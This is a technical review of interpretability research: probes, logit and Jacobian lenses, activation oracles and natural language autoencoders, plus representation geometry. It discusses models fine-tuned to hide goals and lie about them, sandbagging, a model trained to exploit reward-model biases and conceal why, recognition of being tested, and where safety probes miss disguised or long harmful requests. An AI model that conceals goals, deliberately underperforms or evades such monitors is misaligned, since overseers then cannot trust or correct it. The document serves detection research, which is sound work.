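A text classifier that uses only word statistics can be a strong baseline. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) tested whether models encode the kind of thinking a question calls for, using the levels of Bloom's taxonomy from education research. A classifier using TF-IDF, a weighted count of words, reached 73 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent for chance. The probes did better, so the hidden states may contain something more, but the wording alone is enough to predict most of the labels.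 *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence about a model's internals only to the extent that it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label. Some probes clearly beat a text classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the probe did significantly better than a word-statistics classifier on the evaluation data.

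Length is another common confound. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that are supposed to show whether a model recognises a test. The test prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the everyday prompts 113, so a probe could have separated them by length alone. The researchers removed this shortcut by sampling equal numbers of both kinds from each length range. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) measured how well probes on sentence embeddings (single vectors for whole sentences) predict the number of simple statements in a sentence. Counting the tokens gave a correlation of 0.810, higher than two of the three probes. With length controlled, correlations for several formulas from psycholinguistics fell to zero or below. The probes kept correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, so they had detected something besides length, but much less than their raw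 scores suggested.

Another check, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends, is to run the same probe on a network with random weights.

### Probes for deception

Reading a model's hidden states could in principle catch lies that no reader of its text would notice, since a lie and an honest statement can look the same. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where the model might deceive without being told to. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie.

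In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two of these probes, built for the model Llama-3.3-70B, on falsehoods that were not meant to fool anyone. The model gave sarcastic answers, played a game called "Wrong Answers Only", or recited an actor's line about a grandmother's surgery. The probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of these responses as deceptive, but less than 36 percent of responses in which the model translated or paraphrased a lie.

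These results are evidence against the claim that the probes detect an intention to deceive. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the probes detect false statements, because a sarcastic answer is false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) nevertheless argues that such probes detect intent. It bases this on the finding that the choice of system prompt (the standing instructions for how the model should behave) explained 70.6 percent of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5 percent. But a probe that responded to the style of the instructions would show the same pattern.

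To test whether a probe detects deception, researchers need examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something, and they find three obstacles to labelling it.

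- **Reflexes:** a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have no aim regarding Alice's beliefs.
- **Role-play:** when a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a breach to hide, it denied the breach but also wrote stage directions, as if composing fiction.
- **Changed beliefs:** when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was so hard to talk out of this that "lying" may be the wrong description.

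A narrower target is any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Researchers then don't have to establish a motive, but they still have to show that the model believes the statement is false.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wording matters even for this narrower target. The study used Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of the Liars' Bench datasets, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have been shown to know. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any hidden states.

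They then compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Directions derived from the model playing deceptive and honest characters did no better than random directions on this set. A direction built from scripted denials worked better. They had an AI assistant, Claude Opus, write 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each question with the same denial, and took the difference of means. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The two sets of questions differed in topic, and a text classifier could tell them apart 95 percent of the time. But the direction also worked on lies that shared no question with its training set, which makes its success harder to explain by topic alone.

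The strongest recent result comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI. The team trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half truthful and half false, with length controlled. The falsehoods contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so identifying them did not require working out a particular model's beliefs. The team then tested the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it.

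In the clearest test, two versions gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The best probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, although the text contained no clue to which was lying. In the wider test, a probe had to distinguish each version's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it did not have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the worst. This probe was a small transformer, flexible enough to learn a lot by itself, but its training data did not indicate which version had which goal.

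The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the denial was true, but questioning the models recovered it about as well as the probe did. When the researchers asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A probe learns a rule that fits its training examples, but many different rules may fit them equally well. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played lies by Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 on a trading bot's false report, 0.874 when the bot was asked to confirm that report, and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms.

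New probes trained on each of the other datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the hidden states did contain the information and the first probe had learned the wrong direction. A better direction was available even in the role-play data. Restricting the probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the hidden states, while still training it only on role-play, raised its AUROC by more than 0.2 on both of the harder datasets. But choosing those components required labelled examples of the new lies, so this shows what is possible and is not a ready-made solution.

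Small changes to a prompt can also change the direction a probe finds. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared the directions that probes for true and false statements found with and without extra text in the prompt. Even when the extra text did not ask about truth, the two directions were very different in most layers.

The same problem appeared in a commercial system when Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69 percent of harmful requests in short prompts, but 99.13 percent when the request came with a very long stretch of code. This is largely because averaging dilutes the scores of a short request in a long prompt. If a request takes up 90 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it has one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average.

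The probe they selected for further testing instead averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest result. It missed 3.03 percent of the long-prompt attacks, although it was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts reduced the figure to 1.34 percent but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the highest result can cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they contain more windows. A simple linear probe with a different moving average missed only 1.73 percent of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.55 percent of harmless long prompts, compared with 1.23 percent for the selected probe. The selected probe missed 42.46 percent of harmful requests when another model disguised them as stories.

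### A detector does not have to be an explanation

A probe can still be useful for screening prompts when nobody knows what the direction w stands for. The work of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google now runs in its public Gemini products. A probe reuses hidden states that the model has already computed, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each prompt. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the remaining 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide.

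*AgentDecept* (2026) shows even more clearly that a probe can detect behaviour without explaining it. Its probes read the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash while that model processed records of what Gemini agents had done. A probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. It had no access to Gemini's hidden states, but it could still flag suspicious records for a person to check.

A detector has to work at a fixed alarm threshold, which a good AUROC does not guarantee. The same probe caught 56.8 percent of the falsified records at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at one that flagged 1 percent. If a detector with the second set of rates checked a million statements, a thousand of them lies, it would catch 189 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Detection gets worse when the inputs change. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours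 in Large Language Models* (2026), five deception probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data and caught between 2 and 8 percent of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. A probe used as a detector has to perform well at the chosen threshold on the kind of input it will receive, including attempts to evade it. It may rely on a confound if the confound holds in deployment. To show that a model's hidden states contain a property, the probe has to beat text-only baselines and suitable controls, or work where the text is identical. To show that one direction stands for lying in general, the same direction has to work on new kinds of lie without retraining. Showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention, whatever the probe's score.

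### When a failed probe counts against a claim

A probe can fail to detect a property that the model does represent, so a researcher has to rule out other causes before treating the failure as evidence of absence. The probe may be reading the wrong layer. On the hazardous questions, the Liars' Bench probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20, which means it usually ranked honest answers above lies. Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe built in the same way at the middle layer ranked them well. That probe still caught none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold, so a researcher who only counted flagged answers would have missed the signal. The way a probe combines tokens can also hide a property, as in the long Gemini prompts.

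If a probe fails on new data, the researcher should train another probe on that data. If the second probe succeeds, as it did for Yoo and Skapars, the first probe's failure is evidence that its direction isn't general, but not that the information is absent. If the second probe also fails, there is much stronger evidence that the information is absent, provided there were enough training examples. The researcher can check this by testing whether the same procedure, with the same number of examples, finds a property known to be present.

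The labels may also be wrong. The hidden-goal model on which Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of only 0.63 had been trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it. They found signs that the model did not believe it had this goal when asked, in which case its denial was not a lie. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the same doubt about many models trained to lie. Researchers could use this explanation to excuse any failure, so they need to test for the belief separately and before they see the probe's score.

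Finally, the probe must be able to detect the form of representation that the claim describes. A linear probe's failure is evidence against a linear representation but not much evidence against a more complicated one. Smith and colleagues point out that lies might not share any internal mechanism, in which case no single probe would find them all.

When Llama-3.1-8B adds months, Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the answer in the later layers, but not at the layer where the addition starts. Since their search could detect such a circle when there was one, the failure to find one at the earlier layer is evidence against the claim that the model adds months by moving round a circle there.

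## Can hidden states be translated into words?

A probe tests only for the property its builder chose. Researchers who train one to detect which month a model is encoding may miss other properties that nobody thought to label. Two kinds of tool put a hidden state into words without a new labelled dataset for each property. A lens produces a ranked list of vocabulary items, and a verbalizer, which is a second language model, writes sentences. The words are easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they describe the hidden state or are only a plausible guess.

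### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist took the step that turns a transformer's final hidden state into word probabilities and applied it to hidden states from the middle of a model. The result is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's last normalisation, W_U is the matrix that scores every vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This works in late layers, where the hidden state already resembles the final one. Earlier layers encode information differently, and there the lens often produces gibberish.

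Belrose and colleagues tried to fix this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which first passes h through a linear map trained for that layer. Training brings the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final output, so nobody has to label any data. But this teaches the lens to predict the final answer even when the model is still at an intermediate step. On "six months after August", a tuned lens should show "February" as soon as it can predict that answer, even if the model is still working with the sum of 14 that Feucht and colleagues found.

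Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It replaces the trained map with a measured one. A small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final hidden state at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the size of each of these effects. The team computed such matrices on a thousand prompts and averaged them:

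J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over all prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards.

The lens uses this matrix in place of all the layers after ℓ:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h)).

In Llama-3.1-8B, J(ℓ) would have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If it left h unchanged, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates a hidden state's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one particular prompt. For example, a change in one direction might raise the score of "fourteen" by 1 in every prompt, while a change in another raises it by 3 in half the prompts and lowers it by 3 in the rest. The average effect is 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the lens broadly favours directions in which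 a small change grows strongly and has similar effects across contexts. The lens may therefore miss a property that matters only in special contexts.

The tuned lens is a regression, so it learns which outputs tend to follow a hidden state. The Jacobian lens instead uses derivatives, which measure how changing the hidden state affects the likelihood of each output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts requiring unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of those steps. They considered the older logit lens more useful for finding the steps, though less reliable than the Jacobian lens, especially in earlier layers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the Jacobian lens listed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

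The Jacobian lens is an approximation because it applies derivatives, which describe small changes, to the whole hidden state. In roughly the first third of the model, its word lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they switch to the next word of the output. Each entry is a single token, but many concepts take several. Proposed extensions handle longer phrases, but a list still doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A list containing "August", "six" and "add" could mean that the model is adding six months to August, or only that it has read a sentence with those words in it.

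Trained lenses have become practical for larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) present OmniLens, which limits each map to a correction built from two narrow matrices. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, their standard setting uses about 0.5 million adjustable numbers per map, compared with 16.8 million for a full map. They trained 482 lenses on Llama-3.3-70B, covering six points in every layer. Earlier trained lenses had only been used on models with up to 20 billion parameters. In a test on GPT-2, the small lens and the full one chose the same top word 89 percent of the time at the last layer, but only 70 percent on average across layers. OmniLens also learns to predict the model's output, so, like the tuned lens, it can produce a word before the model itself has computed it.

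### Models that describe hidden states

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about that model's hidden states. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as whether a text is positive, and a row of placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds a recorded hidden state v to the oracle's own early-layer hidden state h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

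h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then writes an answer in the usual way. Its training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the target model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to reproduce the words just before or after the recorded tokens. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

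The training questions about instructions and texts, however, need answers that researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The verbalizer receives a hidden state and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match, which the team reports as

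variance explained = 1 − (mean squared distance from h to its reconstruction) / (mean squared distance from h to the average hidden state).

Always guessing the average hidden state would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both models in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) start as copies of the target model. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the team initially trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was shown the text leading up to each hidden state and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases. This initial training brought variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Describing one hidden state takes hundreds of tokens, so the team considers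 it impractical to describe the hidden state at every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Tests on models with planted secrets

Researchers can't look up what a hidden state contains, so they test verbalizers on models in which they have planted known information. One set consists of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues recorded hidden states while a model deflected requests for its secret word, then asked their oracle for the word. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used hidden states. It had learned only from the original Gemma, so it had never encountered the secrets.

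In another test, versions of Llama-3.3-70B followed coded instructions that they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method that used hidden states. But researchers got better results than either without using hidden states, by beginning the user's message with words like "The secret is" and letting the model complete it.

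Such hit rates need a null control, because a verbalizer may mention some words regardless of its input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked how often descriptions of one secret-keeping model named another model's secret. This was rare for most words. For one base model, however, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models with a different secret, so a correct "book" is weak evidence that the verbalizer detected the secret.

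The most elaborate test is an auditing game that uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Researchers first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias favours recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

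Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. Depending on the condition, it could talk to the target, search the training data, read NLA descriptions, or inspect the dictionary entries that a sparse autoencoder found in the hidden states. To win, the auditor had to establish in its report that the target knew its habits exploited known errors in reward models, so noticing the chocolate was not enough. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

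The relative improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in most runs, and the set-up favoured the NLA in two ways. First, the team read hidden states from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on hidden states two-thirds of the way through the model did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Second, the team extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is the kind an NLA supplies. They tuned the rubric against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand, then left it unchanged for all runs. When the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, which included the fake study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When it could also search the data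 from later training stages, the NLA raised the win rate.

### How closely do planted secrets resemble natural ones?

Training on a narrow set of examples may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) by giving small models one of three habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They made 61 models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the habits with Activation Oracles, the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states and observing how the output changes.

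How easily the tools detected a habit depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed the habit into one stage of a model's original training, which often made it harder to detect than a habit added afterwards. Habits learned by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder still to detect. These models have only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Even so, a tool's success rate on a single planted secret doesn't show how well it would detect secrets in general.

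Developers of both oracles and NLAs contributed to *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a test on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent looked for unexpected responses and edited the prompt to find their causes. For example, when Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

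The team then showed another agent the original transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Access to an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder did not improve the predictions. This held for both target models and for predictors from three companies. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the NLA's outputs explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that worked.

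This test is harder for the tools than a search for a secret word, because the transcript already contains much of what the predictor needs. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar gap when models answered questions that came with a hint. A linear probe could find information about the hint in the hidden state, but no monitor could get it from the text that two NLAs, an Activation Oracle and the logit lens produced from that same state. The oracle's descriptions made one monitor slightly worse than its baseline at telling whether the model had used the hint.

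### Whose knowledge does a description contain?

Suppose a verbalizer receives the hidden states for "six months after August" and correctly answers "February". It may have recovered the question from the hidden states and worked out the answer itself. If so, its answer is not evidence of how the target model adds months. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on earlier verbalizers in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They use "privileged information" to mean information that a researcher can get from a model's internals but not by prompting it.

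The first tests used questions such as which currency a country uses. A trained verbalizer reading Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states scored 0.64 on average. The same model also scored 0.64 when given only the original text and the question. For Ministral 8B, the text-only version scored higher, at 0.68 against 0.61. Answering the questions from text that a trained model had reconstructed from the hidden states worked about as well as the verbalizer on most of the tasks. Tests of this kind therefore can't show that a verbalizer reports anything beyond the input text.

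The researchers then taught target models facts about invented people, which a verbalizer could not get from the text. When the facts fitted stereotypes about the names, the verbalizer identified the country of origin 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 percent, and the verbalizer's answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the foods, sports and countries were also invented, it got no answers right.

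The zeros don't prove that verbalizers ignore the target model, because the facts may not have been readable in those hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Their verbalizers reached about 14 percent accuracy on open models, compared with 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer, and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models answered over 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their knowledge may not have been robustly encoded. Together with the Taboo results, the verbalizers' scores show that verbalizers can convey information that is in neither the text nor their own training, but not where any particular answer came from. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the oracle work that an oracle might infer from clues that a user is Irish when the target model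 has not.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the text-only comparison for NLAs. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own hidden states than when it read the text, under almost all of 32 phrasings. This suggests that Qwen encodes more about these properties than it can report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues are in the text, and the verbalizer may have learned to infer the properties from them itself.

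The objection also applies to the auditing game. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so the verbalizer's weights already contained knowledge of the fictional Oxford study. This hardly matters to an auditor, who wants to discover what the model has learned, but it weakens the claim that the knowledge was in the hidden states. Giving the same verbalizer hidden states from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show where the knowledge came from. If its output still included references to biased reward models, the information would be coming from its own weights.

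### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain plainly false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about the model's reasoning.

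*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the problem to the reward. A good reconstruction shows only that the description was enough to identify the hidden state, and the description could still be false. In principle, the two models could use "the text is about rabbits" as their signal for August.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed this kind of private code in small artificial settings. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto also tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by replacing individual claims with false alternatives. This clearly worsened the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of specific claims. The true share is probably higher, since the method often missed topics known to be present.

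Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions were only slightly worse afterwards, so the models were not relying on peculiar wording. But these changes preserve the meaning of each statement, so they would not reveal a code made of false statements.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made false claims about the text at a roughly constant rate throughout training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding verifiable statements during a short final phase of training. When they applied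 this reward throughout, the descriptions became vague.

Another remedy is to ask the same question repeatedly and check whether the answers agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers for each item in a Taboo test and kept only the items on which at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the items remained. Checking for agreement protects against random guesses, but not against a verbalizer's consistent biases, such as a tendency to output "book".

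### Suggesting a claim and testing one

Translations are most useful for suggesting claims that researchers can check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions of the hidden states mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The Anthropic researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The descriptions could have been useful here even with many errors, because the evidence came from the training data.

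A translation can also test a claim if researchers decide beforehand which words would count for or against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something close to this to test whether Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. They translated the hidden states at 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the resulting descriptions referred to an evaluation. This flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, so they treated 4 percent as the approximate noise level. More than 5 percent of transcripts were flagged in 10 of 16 test sets, and in seven of those sets the model never mentioned being tested.

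They also predicted that the rate would rise when they added a vector for "this is a test" to the hidden states, and fall when they subtracted it or made the prompts more realistic. Adding and subtracting the vector had the predicted effects on all six test sets they first tried. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates on all eleven sets, though several differences were within the noise. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspected a test. The verbalizer may also have recognised some exam-like prompts by itself.

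Researchers could test the months example in a similar way. If Llama-3.1-8B adds six and eight before converting the sum to a month, the Jacobian lens should rank "14" above "February" at the last token somewhere between layers 18 and 22. For a question whose sum is 11, "11" should appear instead of "14". If neither number appeared, that would count against the claim, but only if the lens can find such sums in ordinary arithmetic problems. Neither a lens nor a verbalizer can test whether the months form a circle, because researchers have to measure the distances and angles between hidden states directly.

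## What shape do representations have, and what does the shape show?

The claim that a model represents the months in a circle is about the distances and angles between its hidden states. These are easy to compute but hard to interpret, because hidden states share large components that have nothing to do with months, and because standard methods produce smooth curves from many kinds of data. Even if the circle is real, the model may not use it to add months.

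### Properties as directions

Most research on the geometry of hidden states starts from the linear representation hypothesis. As Modell (2026) explains in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, this is the idea that networks arrange their hidden states so that linear projections can read off the important properties. A linear projection is a weighted sum of the entries, like the w·h of a linear probe. In the simplest version, each property has a fixed direction, and the hidden state is a sum:

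h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + everything else.

Here d₁ might be the direction for "August" and s₁ how strongly August is present. A related idea, superposition, is that directions for different properties only have to be nearly at right angles, so a model can represent more properties than it has dimensions.

Some properties seem to need more than one direction, so Modell's general version replaces s₁d₁ with a point φ(z) that depends on the value z, such as the month. The points for all values of z form a manifold, a smooth curve or surface. A circle of months still fits the linear representation hypothesis, because each of its two coordinates is a linear projection. But the shape limits what a probe can read within that plane. A straight line can separate June, July and August from the other months, but not the seven months with 31 days from the rest.

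Fixed directions are also only an approximation. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about a thousand words into a neutral prompt and into prompts that stressed, for example, the words' sensory properties. Changing the prompt typically moved a word's hidden state at 38 to 50 degrees to the average direction of movement. The angle would be 0 degrees if the change simply added a fixed vector, and about 90 degrees if the directions were random, so a single vector captures part of the effect but misses a lot of it.

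### Cosine similarity and principal components

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Whether a given cosine is unusually high can depend on the model. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found an average cosine of about 0.8 between the hidden states of different Wikipedia prompts in Pythia-6.9B, but only about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A cosine of 0.8 is therefore ordinary for such prompts in Pythia-6.9B, even though two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

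An average that high means the vectors share a large component. Take the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, although their second entries have opposite signs. Centring subtracts the average vector, here (10, 0), from both. This leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA first centres the points by subtracting their mean, so a constant shared by all of them doesn't affect the result. But a few dimensions with very large variance can hide structure in the others. Suppose one entry of the activation vector varies with the token's position in the text and has a standard deviation of 100, while the representations of the months lie on a circle of radius 1. The first principal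 component then reflects position, and the plane of the circle holds about 0.01 percent of the variance. A plot of only the first two components won't show the circle, and cosine similarities will mostly reflect position even after centring.

Whitening corrects this by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, so that all have equal variance. However, it also magnifies components that contain mostly noise. Computing it from the twelve monthly averages alone is especially destructive. Twelve points vary in at most eleven directions, and giving all eleven the same variance puts every month at the same distance from every other, which erases the circle. The scaling has to be computed from a broad sample of hidden states. *Context Is King* (2026), a study of how prompts change the geometry of concepts, uses centring, a lighter correction, instead.

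Averaging hidden states before the analysis also helps isolate the property being studied. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) averages all the hidden states for each value of a property and then applies PCA to the averages. If the property is the month, for example, and each month appears in a similar mix of sentences, the effects of position and wording largely cancel out, and most of the remaining variation is due to the month.

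### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

A circle spans two principal components, but its intrinsic dimension is one, because a single number, the angle, gives a point's position on it. The surface of a ball has an intrinsic dimension of two, however many dimensions the surrounding space has.

A common way to estimate this number, the two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN), uses only distances between points. For each point, the researcher measures the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second-nearest, and takes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The number of points within a distance r grows like r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling r doubles the number of points on a line but multiplies it by eight in a solid. In high dimensions, then, the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If the points are spread evenly at random around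 each location, the chance that μ exceeds a value x is x^(−d). The average of ln μ is then 1/d, which gives

d = N / Σ ln μ

for N points. With ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20 and 1.30, the logarithms are 0.049, 0.095, 0.182 and 0.262. They add up to 0.589, and 4/0.589 is about 6.8. With only four points, the standard error is about half the estimate, so researchers use thousands.

The method can fail badly when points are evenly spaced. *IdEst* (2026) applies it to points evenly spaced along a helix, a one-dimensional curve, and the estimate grows towards infinity as the number of points increases. Each point has one neighbour on either side at almost the same distance, so the ratios are close to 1 and their logarithms are close to 0. The method would have the same problem with twelve monthly averages on a perfect circle. An estimator based on the shortest network connecting all the points gives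 the helix its correct dimension of one.

### Why the estimates change across layers

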